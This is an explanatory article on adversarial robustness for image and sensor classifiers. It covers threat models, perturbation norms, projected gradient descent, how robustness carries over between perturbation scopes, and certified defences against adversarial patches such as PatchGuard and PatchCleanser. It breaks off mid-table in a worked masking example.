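# Perturbation scope in adversarial robustness: which inputs an attacker can change, and what defences cover

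## Adversarial examples, threat models and input channels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. For example, a photograph may look unchanged, but a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes) gives it the wrong label. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to answer correctly despite such alterations. Researchers who study it build attacks as well as defences, because the only practical way to judge most defences is to try to break them.

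The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), although researchers had fooled simple spam filters in similar ways by 2004. Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choice. They succeeded with every image they tried. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but designed changes about one-sixteenth the size reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

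Nobody has settled why adversarial examples exist, but part of the reason seems to be that images contain so many numbers. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have the weakness even before training. When the weights are random and the input has d numbers, one well-chosen step usually changes the answer, and that step need only be about 1/√d as long as the input, up to a constant. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured trained networks using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per image. The inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" spread over roughly 3,060 of those 3,072 dimensions, compared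 with about 10 for real photographs by the same measure. Almost any picture is therefore close to an input the network would label a cat.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the input, y for its correct label and θ for the model's learned weights. The loss, L, is a number that is low when the model gives the correct label with confidence and high when it does not. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves θ alone and adds a change δ to the input to raise it:

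maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ in S

Here S is the set of changes the attacker may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formulation standard. As written, the attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead.

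Researchers usually define S by a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a budget ε, which caps it. Three norms are the most common. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Suppose a grey image has three pixels with brightness values (0.2, 0.5, 0.7), on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

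| Change δ | Altered image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0.5, 0.7) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.3, 0, −0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

An ℓ0 budget of 1 permits only the change in the top row, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits only the change in the bottom row, so the choice of norm determines which kind of attacker the threat model covers.

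At realistic sizes, too, neither the ℓ∞ set nor the ℓ2 set contains the other. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale that digital images use. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in an image by the full amount produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget lets the attacker move one number by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used all three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, while acknowledging that no norm matches human perception exactly.

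### Projected gradient descent

Attackers can't try every δ in S, so they search it, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which the attacker uses to determine whether making each pixel brighter or darker raises the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
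2. Compute the gradient at the current image and keep only its signs.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project: pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid brightness range.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Suppose ε is 0.1, α is 0.04 and the signs stay at (+, −, +) throughout. For simplicity, the search starts at the three-pixel image itself. The first round gives (0.24, 0.46, 0.74) and the second (0.28, 0.42, 0.78). The third would give (0.32, 0.38, 0.82), which changes each pixel by 0.12, more than ε allows, so projection brings it back to (0.30, 0.40, 0.80). The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

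PGD can miss the worst change in S because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were nearly equal in height. They concluded that attacks relying on gradients alone would rarely do much better. This is good evidence about gradient attacks, but there could still be an isolated higher peak that some other method might find.

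### Adversarial training, and the difference between testing and proof

In adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images to find damaging versions, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those versions with their correct labels. Formally, the trainer picks θ to minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss over S, so the trained model depends on the choice of S.

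The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the single-step attack at larger budgets, the networks adapted to that attack's narrow range of outputs and had no resistance to PGD. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step attack and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD.

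Robust accuracy has improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the same budget keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The 45.8% came from a different test. The model scores 93.6% on clean images, but that is about six points below the best ordinary model. Salvatore and colleagues measured an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of zero.

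Adversarial training is an empirical defence, meaning that it is supported by the failure of known attacks. A score of 75% under attack means that the attacks found no damaging change for 75% of the images. A better attack might find some, so the score is an upper bound on the true figure. This bound can be loose. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded on every image.

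A certified defence comes with a proof that no change in S can alter the answer for a given input, which gives a lower bound instead. The proof doesn't cover changes outside S. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the labels, and the defender can calculate an ℓ2 distance within which the most common label stays the same. Another method, formal verification, analyses the network's arithmetic to establish which outputs are possible. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists both methods, along with adversarial training, as the defences that have proved resilient. It also notes that smoothing lowers accuracy and typically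 yields a guarantee for only some inputs, while formal verification is slow and scales poorly to large networks.

### Threat models

Every robustness figure so far holds only under certain conditions, which a threat model specifies. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

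An attacker may aim to cause any error or only a particular kind. Makers of malware detectors, for example, care mostly about malicious programs that pass as harmless, because few attackers would try to make a harmless program look malicious.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its design and weights and can compute gradients directly, as PGD requires. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, but can still find adversarial examples. According to NIST, recent methods need fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original model.

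An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as their knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a defence that the attacker knows. Some defences, for instance, happen to flatten or scramble the gradient that PGD follows. PGD then fails even though the damaging inputs still exist, but an attacker who understands this can estimate the gradient from queries or switch to a different loss. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very little use. Two studies cited by NIST support this view. One broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and the other broke thirteen defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks also got past many, though not all, existing defences for object detectors.

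An attacker's powers are the things it can change. NIST lists many, including the training data, the model's weights and the source code. Adversarial examples need only one power on the list, control over the inputs to a trained model. Researchers tend to limit that power further by requiring the size of the change, measured by a norm, to stay within a budget. The threat model in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) is typical of recent work. The attacker wants any wrong label or a chosen one, knows everything including the defence, and can only add a perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε.

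This narrowing is useful because a norm and a budget make robustness measurable. Carlini and colleagues expect that a model which fails this artificial test will almost certainly fail against real attackers, but they add that passing it does not imply robustness to more realistic threats. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) sorts attacks by goal, specificity and knowledge, and recommends broader threat models that also cover noise, distortion and changes in the kind of data a system meets. Its three headings do not cover which part of the input the attacker can reach.

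### Channels beyond red, green and blue

In image processing, a channel is one of the red, green and blue layers of a picture. Carlini and Wagner counted a pixel as changed if any of its three colours had changed, and saw no point in a measure under which an attacker could alter one colour layer but not another. That is reasonable for photographs, but not for systems that take in data from several instruments or data that isn't an image. Such systems need a broader definition, in which an input channel is any separately identifiable part of what the system receives.

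A satellite image classifier labels land as forest, crops, buildings and so on. Its main input is a stack of spectral bands (blue, green, red and several infrared), each recording light in one range of wavelengths. Some classifiers also take the place and date, since bare ground can mean different things in January and July. An attacker who lays painted sheeting on a field changes many bands at once, in proportions that depend on the paint. With access to the file, an attacker could change a single band or only the date.

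A system that reads medical scans receives an image and a header, the block of data at the front of the file that records details such as the patient's age, the scanner's settings and the real-world size of a pixel. Software often uses the header to prepare the image for the model, so an attacker who edits the header can change the model's input without changing any stored pixels.

A robot policy is a model that turns observations into movements. Its input channels are typically one or more cameras, an instruction in words ("put the cup on the shelf") and joint readings, which give the current angle of each joint. A sticker on the table affects only the camera input. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, lists visual and language inputs among those that attackers manipulate, and cautions against comparing success rates across threat models. The joint readings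 travel over the robot's own wiring, so a designer may well treat them as a trusted channel, meaning one that the attacker is assumed unable to change.

An attack's perturbation scope is which channels the attacker can change and whether they can change several at once. A norm and a budget on the image leave most of this scope unstated. Extra channels might help the defender, because if an attacker changes only one, the others remain as a check. NIST reports some evidence that models combining several kinds of data resist attacks better, and other evidence that they fail when the attacker targets every kind at once. If a defence works when an attacker changes one part of the input, does it still work when the attacker changes another part, or every part?

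## What perturbation scope means, and when robustness carries over

Robustness carries over if the defence handles every change the attacker can make. Checking this requires an exact description of both sets of changes.

### A notation for scope

Write the input as k channels, x = (x₁, …, x_k), where each channel is a list of numbers such as one colour layer or one sensor's readings. The attacker adds a change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_k). The permitted set S then follows from three entries:

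1. The groups of channels that the attacker can change together, and which part of each channel is within reach. The attacker is free to leave any channel in a group alone.
2. A budget for each channel, ε₁ to ε_k, with a norm to measure it.
3. A coordination rule, which states what combinations of changes the attacker can make. Coordination is free if the attacker can set every value independently, with all the others in view. It is tied if one cause moves several values at once.

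A change belongs to S if it satisfies all three. Scope consists of the first and third entries.

Suppose a vehicle has a colour camera with three channels (R, G and B) and a thermal camera with one (T), and both produce 224×224-pixel images.

| Attack | Groups of channels | Part within reach | Budget per value | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the colour image | {R, G, B} | The same 50×50 square in each | Any valid value | Free |
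| ℓ∞ change to the colour image | {R, G, B} | Every pixel | 4/255 | Free |
| One-sensor attack | {R, G, B} or {T} | Every pixel | Any valid value | Free within the sensor |
| All-sensor attack | {R, G, B, T} | Every pixel | A separate limit for each sensor | Free, or tied if one object causes both changes |

The one-sensor attack needs two groups because the attacker can take over either camera but not both. A plain list of vulnerable channels would be the same for the last two rows.

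The coordination rule matters in practice. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied a network at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that helps operators align a crystal, which steers stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. The network reads two radiation monitors, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. The "attacker" here is worst-case noise. The change to monitor c at time t is

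δ(t, c) = a_c · s(t) + b_c · r(t, c)

where s is a disturbance that both monitors share, because both respond to the same beam, and r is electronic noise particular to each. Both s and r stay between −1 and 1, and a_c and b_c are the budgets. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1 for both monitors. Each reading can then move by up to 0.4, but the two changes can never differ by more than 0.2. A plain limit of 0.4 per channel would let them differ by 0.8, with one monitor falling while the other rises. That is roughly the pattern of a well-aligned crystal, so leaving out the tie would credit the noise with a power it doesn't have.

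The same system shows why a threat model should describe scope at the point where the attacker changes the data. Before classification, software rescales each window of readings by its own mean and standard deviation, so changing one raw reading shifts every rescaled value for that monitor in the window. As Fink and colleagues point out, a tester who attacks the rescaled values directly may create an input that no change to the raw signal could produce.

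### Scope, budget, knowledge and goal

Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 does not change the scope. Giving the attacker the model's weights lets them search S more effectively but does not change S. Changing the attacker's goal from any wrong label to a chosen one changes the loss they optimise over S.

Published threat models often don't state their scope, so readers have to infer it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, for example, limits the change δ by ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Since δ has an entry for every number in the input, the formula puts the whole input in scope by default. That is a natural reading for a photograph, but for a file with 13 spectral bands and a date it is a strong assumption that a paper should state explicitly.

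*Physical AI* distinguishes attackers' capabilities by access, model knowledge, persistence and physical proximity. Access and proximity largely determine scope. An attacker near a robot can put a sticker in its view, but proximity alone isn't enough to change its joint readings. Persistence is how long a change lasts, which is separate from scope.

The ℓ0 norm blurs the distinction between scope and budget, because an ℓ0 budget limits how many values the attacker can change. A budget of ten lets the attacker change any ten values by any amount. In the notation above, this budget restricts scope to sets of ten values, allows every such set, and leaves the size of the changes unlimited.

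### Three hard cases

The 50×50 patch and the ℓ∞ change both alter all three colours. The patch covers 5% of the image and leaves the other 95% clean, but within the square no colour is left unaltered to compare the others with. The ℓ∞ change is a pixel-space perturbation, made directly to pixel values, and it can reach every pixel and every colour. "Local" can mean few pixels or few channels, so a threat model needs to specify both. A change that reaches more pixels can still be smaller overall. The ℓ∞ change at 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6, while the patch's is about 87 if it changes all 7,500 of its values by their full range.

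The third case is a colour curve of the kind found in photo editors, which sends every pixel through the same function. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, contrast this with the usual additive attack:

additive: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ)

functional: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here each xᵢ is a pixel. Under a functional threat model, two pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour. The simplest example, f(x) = cx, brightens or darkens the whole picture. It has only one parameter but changes every pixel that isn't black, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to scope. A colour curve can change the same channels and pixels as an ℓ∞ perturbation, but under a much stricter coordination rule.

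Some functional attacks have many parameters. Laidlaw and Feizi's ReColorAdv defines f on a 25×25×25 grid of colours and interpolates between the grid points. This takes 46,875 numbers, about 15 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains. The attack is constrained by a limit on how far each colour may move and a penalty for moving similar colours differently. The limit is about 25/255 in each of red, green and blue, three times the usual 8/255, because people notice a uniform shift less than scattered changes of the same size.

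Laidlaw and Feizi also proved that an attacker who combines both methods can make changes that neither allows alone. For example, with an additive budget of 0.1 per pixel and a brightness change of up to 20%, an attacker can darken the three-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) by 20% to get (0.16, 0.40, 0.56), then add 0.1 to the first pixel to get (0.26, 0.40, 0.56). An additive change alone can't produce this image because the third pixel has moved by 0.14. A brightness change alone can't produce it either, because the first pixel is lighter than in the original while the others are darker.

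### Where norms fall short

A norm gives a change the same size regardless of its direction or the image it alters. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the norm with a threat function, d(x, δ), which assigns a number to each pair of input x and change δ. The permitted changes are those for which d(x, δ) ≤ ε. A norm is the special case in which d does not depend on x.

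One example uses a photograph of a rose hip and four changes to it, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Random noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation leave the rose hip recognisable, but the fourth change turns the photograph into a picture of something else. An ℓ∞ budget large enough for the three harmless changes also allows the fourth, and a model that was "robust" to that one, still answering "rose hip", would be wrong.

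Their own threat function measures how far δ moves the image towards training images from other classes. With their default settings, going halfway to such an image scores 1. The saturated rose hip scores 0.38, the noisy one 0.82, the blurred one 1.30 and the one that has changed class 3.16. These scores rank the four images correctly, but the cut-off of 1 they use in their comparisons would still exclude the harmless blur.

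A threat function mainly improves the budget, by better identifying which changes are small enough to leave the correct answer unchanged. It does not by itself determine what an attacker can change. One version uses a mask to count only changes to the main object, and scores a heavily altered background at 0.0. It therefore allows unlimited changes to the background, whether or not a real attacker could make them. A designer can include scope, however, by assigning an infinite threat to every change the attacker cannot make.

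### The inclusion argument

With both sets written down, the main rule for carrying robustness from one to the other is short:

1. The model answers correctly for x + δ, for every change δ in S.
2. Every change in another set, T, is also in S.
3. Therefore the model answers correctly for every change in T.

Robustness on S does not guarantee robustness on T if T contains even one change outside S. For any model that is robust on S, altering its answer at that one extra input makes it fail on T but leaves it robust on S.

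Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the adversarial error rate for a set S of perturbations as the share of inputs for which at least one perturbation in S causes an error. Enlarging S can therefore raise the error rate but never lower it.

The second premise has to hold for budgets as well as channels. Robustness to an all-sensor attack at 4/255 covers a one-sensor attack at 4/255, but not an attacker who replaces one sensor's readings entirely, even though that attacker reaches fewer channels. The patch and ℓ∞ attacks share only faint changes inside the square, so a guarantee against either leaves most of the other uncovered. The gap is wider still when the attacker works at a different stage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adversarial training may harden a classifier around each test input without detecting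 a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted through the training data.

The first premise is hard to establish by testing, because an attack can miss damaging changes. In Laidlaw and Feizi's results, for example, one network kept 4.6% accuracy against three attacks combined but only 2.7% against one of the three alone. The combined attacker could have made every change that the single attacker made, so the true accuracy against the combination can't be higher than 2.7%. The combined attack missed some damaging changes that the single attack found. A tester who wants to claim robustness on a large set should therefore also attack its smaller parts separately.

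Robustness to each of two sets of changes doesn't guarantee robustness to changes that combine them. Suppose three sensors each feed a separate classifier and the system takes a majority vote. If all three classifiers are right initially, an attacker who can change any one sensor's input without limit can't alter the result, but an attacker who controls two sensors can. Tramèr and Boneh studied attacks that blend two kinds of change, each at reduced strength. They proved that, for a linear classifier, blending two kinds of norm-limited noise gains the attacker nothing over choosing the better one for each input, but that blending ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts does help the attacker in the simple setting they studied. Developers can train against several sets at once, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposes a form of PGD to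 do this, but the resulting robustness still covers only the changes in those sets.

Robustness to one set of perturbations can even rule out robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a made-up task in which the label is +1 or −1. One input value usually equals the label. The other values, say 10,000 of them, each average 0.02 times the label, with random noise of size 1. A classifier that relies on the single strong value resists an attacker who shifts every value by 0.04, but fails against one who can change that value by 2. A classifier that adds up the weak values has the opposite problem. Their sum averages 200 times the label, so changing one value by 2 hardly matters, but shifting all of them by 0.04 can move the sum by 400 and reverse its sign. Tramèr and Boneh showed that no classifier for this task can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the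 two attacks. Real data are much more complicated, as they acknowledge, so their proof establishes only that the conflict can occur. Still, a designer choosing between one good sensor and many weak ones must also decide which attacker to expect.

Defences sometimes work outside the set of perturbations they were built for, and researchers have measured this transfer between several kinds of pixel change. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes the loss respond less steeply to changes in the input, which helps against more than one kind of change. These results are compatible with the inclusion argument, which limits what a guarantee implies, not how well a defence can perform in a test. But transfer depends on the particular model and attack, so someone has to measure it again for each new scope.

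### What happens when a system gains channels

Set inclusion can be used to compare robustness to two sets of input changes only when the model stays the same. Adding spectral bands to a classifier changes both the model and the set of possible input changes, so the effect on robustness needs a different argument.

A 224×224 image with three bands has 150,528 values, so under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 the largest permitted change has an ℓ2 length of (4/255) × √150,528, or about 6.1. With 13 bands, the image has 652,288 values and the length is about 12.7. The largest change is more than twice as long, but if the new bands are about as bright as the old ones, the image's own ℓ2 length grows by about the same factor. These lengths alone therefore do not show that the 13-band system is weaker, because that depends on how the loss responds to the change.

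For small changes, the loss is close to a straight-line function of δ. If g is its gradient with respect to the input, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Each δᵢ has size at most ε, so each term adds at most ε|gᵢ|, and it adds exactly that when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The largest possible increase is therefore ε times the ℓ1 norm of g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If g is (2, −1, 0.5) and ε is 0.1, the loss can rise by up to 0.35, or by up to 0.25 if the attacker can't change the middle value. If each channel j has its own budget ε_j, the largest increase is the sum, over the channels in scope, of ε_j times the ℓ1 norm of that channel's gradient.

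Each reachable channel thus adds to the total, but a network with more inputs may depend less on each one. If the typical gradient shrank in proportion to 1/d, the total would stay constant. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d. Designers start a network with random weights, scaled so that signals stay roughly the same size through the layers. For a neuron with d inputs, this requires weights of typical size 1/√d, because random contributions partly cancel. An attacker chooses the sign of each change so that nothing cancels, and the total becomes d × ε × 1/√d, or ε√d. By this reasoning, going from three bands to 13 multiplies the attacker's effect by √(13/3), about 2.1.

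Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d growth for a wide class of networks, including convolutional ones. The proof assumes that the weights are random, independent between layers and scaled in the standard way, and that each unit passes on its signal half the time regardless of the weights. These conditions hold well at the start of training but not afterwards. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same growth appears only if the budget rises with √d, which keeps the average change per pixel constant. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, the first-order effect at initialisation does not grow.

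To test whether the pattern persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew with √d. Adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Averaging neighbouring values inside the network also helped, though less than the theory predicted.

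The main objection is that extra inputs are often near-copies of existing ones. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and so are many neighbouring spectral bands. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness is unchanged if the ℓ2 budget grows by a factor of b to match the larger image. Ordinary training produced weaker classifiers at larger sizes, but they attribute this to the training. They also found that a classifier for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 numbers per image, was far easier to fool than one for enlarged digits with 3,136. This suggests that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of inputs.

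Both sides can be right, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier reads two identical bands, each with value v, and computes a score w₁v + w₂v. On clean data only the sum w₁ + w₂ matters, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 work as well as 5.5 and −4.5. An attacker who can change each band separately by up to ε can shift the score by up to ε with the first pair of weights and 10ε with the second. The duplicate band does no harm if the weights are well chosen, but fitting clean data does not favour the first pair over the second.

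Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved a version of this for simple two-layer networks in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. As the number of redundant dimensions grows, the network stays accurate on clean data, but the ℓ∞ change needed to cause an error shrinks towards zero. The changes that cause errors are in directions in which real data never vary. Haldar et al. suggest that adversarial training may close the gap because it supplies examples in those directions.

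Evidence from larger images mostly suggests that image size affects the robustness of networks as people actually train them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes and tested many network designs, including some built for robustness. As resolution rose, attacks became easier, and the extra difficulty of forcing a chosen label rather than any wrong one fell. Yet real images also became more concentrated in a small part of the space of possible images, contrary to what most geometric theories of the effect assume, so the cause remains open. However, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that under most attacks, robustness also worsened when images were very small. And with adversarial training,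 Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got a better balance of accuracy and robustness from genuine 256×256 photographs than from shrunken copies.

These experiments all varied the number of pixels, so applying their results to spectral bands is an extrapolation. The two-band example suggests that the attacker's coordination rule will matter a lot. Someone who edits the file can push two correlated bands in opposite directions and exploit weights like 5.5 and −4.5. If painted sheeting brightens both bands equally by ε, the score moves by only ε, whichever weights the classifier has learned.

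## Defences against localised patches

Limiting the scope of an attack can help a defender even when the attacker can make changes of any size within that scope. A sticker on a road sign can carry any pattern, but the rest of the photograph is unchanged and usually shows enough to recognise the sign. Certified defences against patches rely on this unchanged part of the image.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker can set pixels to any values, but only within one contiguous region whose maximum size the defender knows. The region can be anywhere, including on top of the main object. The defender doesn't know where it is, so they can't simply paint it grey and classify the rest of the image.

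Early defences relied on heuristics, such as painting over suspicious regions or smoothing away sharp detail. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed that simple white-box attacks easily broke most defences of this kind, and they built the first certified defence against patches. It calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network could take under any patch. On CIFAR-10, with patches of 5×5 pixels, it classified 47.8% of clean images correctly and proved for 30.3% of images that no such patch could cause a misclassification.

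### Minority Reports: detecting a patch

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, cover part of the image with a grey square, classify the result, move the square by one pixel and repeat. Against 5×5 patches they use a 7×7 square. Because the square is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, nine neighbouring positions hide a patch completely when it is away from the image's edges, and the attacker has no influence over those nine predictions.

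The defence then looks at every 3×3 block of neighbouring predictions. In the simplest version, a block votes for a class if all nine predictions agree and otherwise abstains. If all the votes are for one class, the defence returns that class. If two classes get votes, it raises an alarm. An attacker who wins votes for a wrong class therefore triggers the alarm, because the block that hides the patch still votes for the right class.

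The proof works for images on which every block votes for the correct class before any attack. If even one block abstains, the proof fails, because the attacker might put the patch there and make all the other blocks vote for the wrong class. The full version replaces unanimity with a threshold on average confidence. On CIFAR-10, one threshold setting gave 92.4% clean accuracy with proofs for 43.8% of images, and another gave 78.8% with proofs for 77.6%. A 32×32 image has 26×26 positions for the square, so each prediction takes 676 runs of the classifier.

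Certified detection guarantees that, for an image x with correct label y, the defence outputs either y or an alarm on every altered image x′ within the threat model. Certified recovery is stronger because it guarantees that the defence outputs y for every such x′. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) divides certified defences into these two kinds. Minority Reports offers detection only, so an attacker can make it raise the alarm every time. That may be acceptable if a person can step in, but a driverless car still has to decide what a road sign says.

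### PatchGuard: limiting how far a patch reaches

PatchGuard offers certified recovery by changing the network. A convolutional network computes many local features, each from a region of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a widely used design, the receptive field is 483×483 pixels, which is larger than the usual 224×224 input. A small patch can therefore affect most of the features. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image, it misclassified 99.9% of their sample from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

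Their main version uses a network with receptive fields of 17×17 pixels. A patch p pixels wide can affect at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features in each direction, where r is the width of the receptive fields in pixels, s is the distance in pixels between their centres, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, the patch can affect at most a 6×6 block of features.

Each feature supplies some evidence for each class, with negative evidence counted as zero. For every class in turn, PatchGuard finds the block of that size with the most evidence, deletes it and adds up the rest. The class with the largest remaining total wins. The proof compares two bounds:

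1. Let t be the evidence for a wrong class outside the features that the patch can touch. The attacker can add any amount, e, inside. The defence deletes the block with the most evidence, which must hold at least e, so the remaining total is at most t.
2. For the correct class, the attacker's best move is to wipe out all the evidence inside the patch's block. The defence then deletes the strongest block that is left, and what remains is the lowest total the correct class can have.

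If the least evidence the correct class can keep exceeds the most any wrong class can reach, for every patch position, no patch can change the answer. Suppose the correct class starts with 100 units of evidence, the patch removes 15 and the defence deletes another 15. The correct class still has 70, so it wins if no other class has more than, say, 40 outside the patch.

Restricting a network to small pieces of an image makes it less accurate. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the pixels, PatchGuard reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. The best undefended networks at the time scored between 80% and 90%.

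### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, returned to covering parts of the image, which works with any classifier, and found a way to recover the label instead of raising an alarm. They start with a set of masks chosen so that every permitted patch fits entirely under at least one of them. The algorithm is:

1. Apply each mask to the image separately and classify each result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
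2. Otherwise, note the most common label and every mask that produced a different one.
3. Take each of those dissenting masks in turn. Keep it in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify again. If all these two-mask predictions agree, return their label.
4. If no dissenting mask passes, return the most common label from step 1.

Step 3 assumes that if the first mask hides the patch, the remaining image is clean, so a second mask should not change the label. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it, and the labels will no longer all agree.

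The proof needs two conditions, from which three claims follow. The first condition, covering, is that for every region the attacker could use, some mask hides all of it. The second, two-mask correctness, is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself.

- **Claim 1.** At least one prediction in step 1 is right. By covering, some mask hides the patch, and the image is then identical to a masked clean image, which the classifier gets right.
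- **Claim 2.** For each dissenting mask in step 3, at least one two-mask prediction is right, because some second mask hides the patch.
- **Claim 3.** If the first mask hides the patch, all its two-mask predictions are right.

By claim 1, the labels in step 1 can't all agree on a wrong answer, and by claim 2, step 3 can't return one. Suppose the algorithm reaches step 4 and the most common label is wrong. The mask that hides the patch gave the right label, so it was one of the dissenters. By claim 3 it passed step 3, so the algorithm would have stopped there with the right answer. Step 4 therefore can't return a wrong answer either.

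To certify an image, the defender checks every pair of masks on the clean version, using its known label. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that pass, is a lower bound on accuracy against any patch of the permitted size. It guarantees nothing about a new photograph whose label nobody has checked. To address this, *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already carry a patch.

### A strip of six cells

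A small example shows how much the proof depends on covering. An image has six cells in a row, all with brightness 0. The classifier labels an image "light" if any cell is brighter than 5 and "dark" otherwise, so the correct label here is "dark". Three masks, A (cells 1 and 2), B (cells 3 and 4) and C (cells 5 and 6), each set their cells to 0. The classifier labels the clean image "dark" under every pair of masks, so two-mask correctness holds.

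| Attack | Under mask A | Under mask B | Under mask C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
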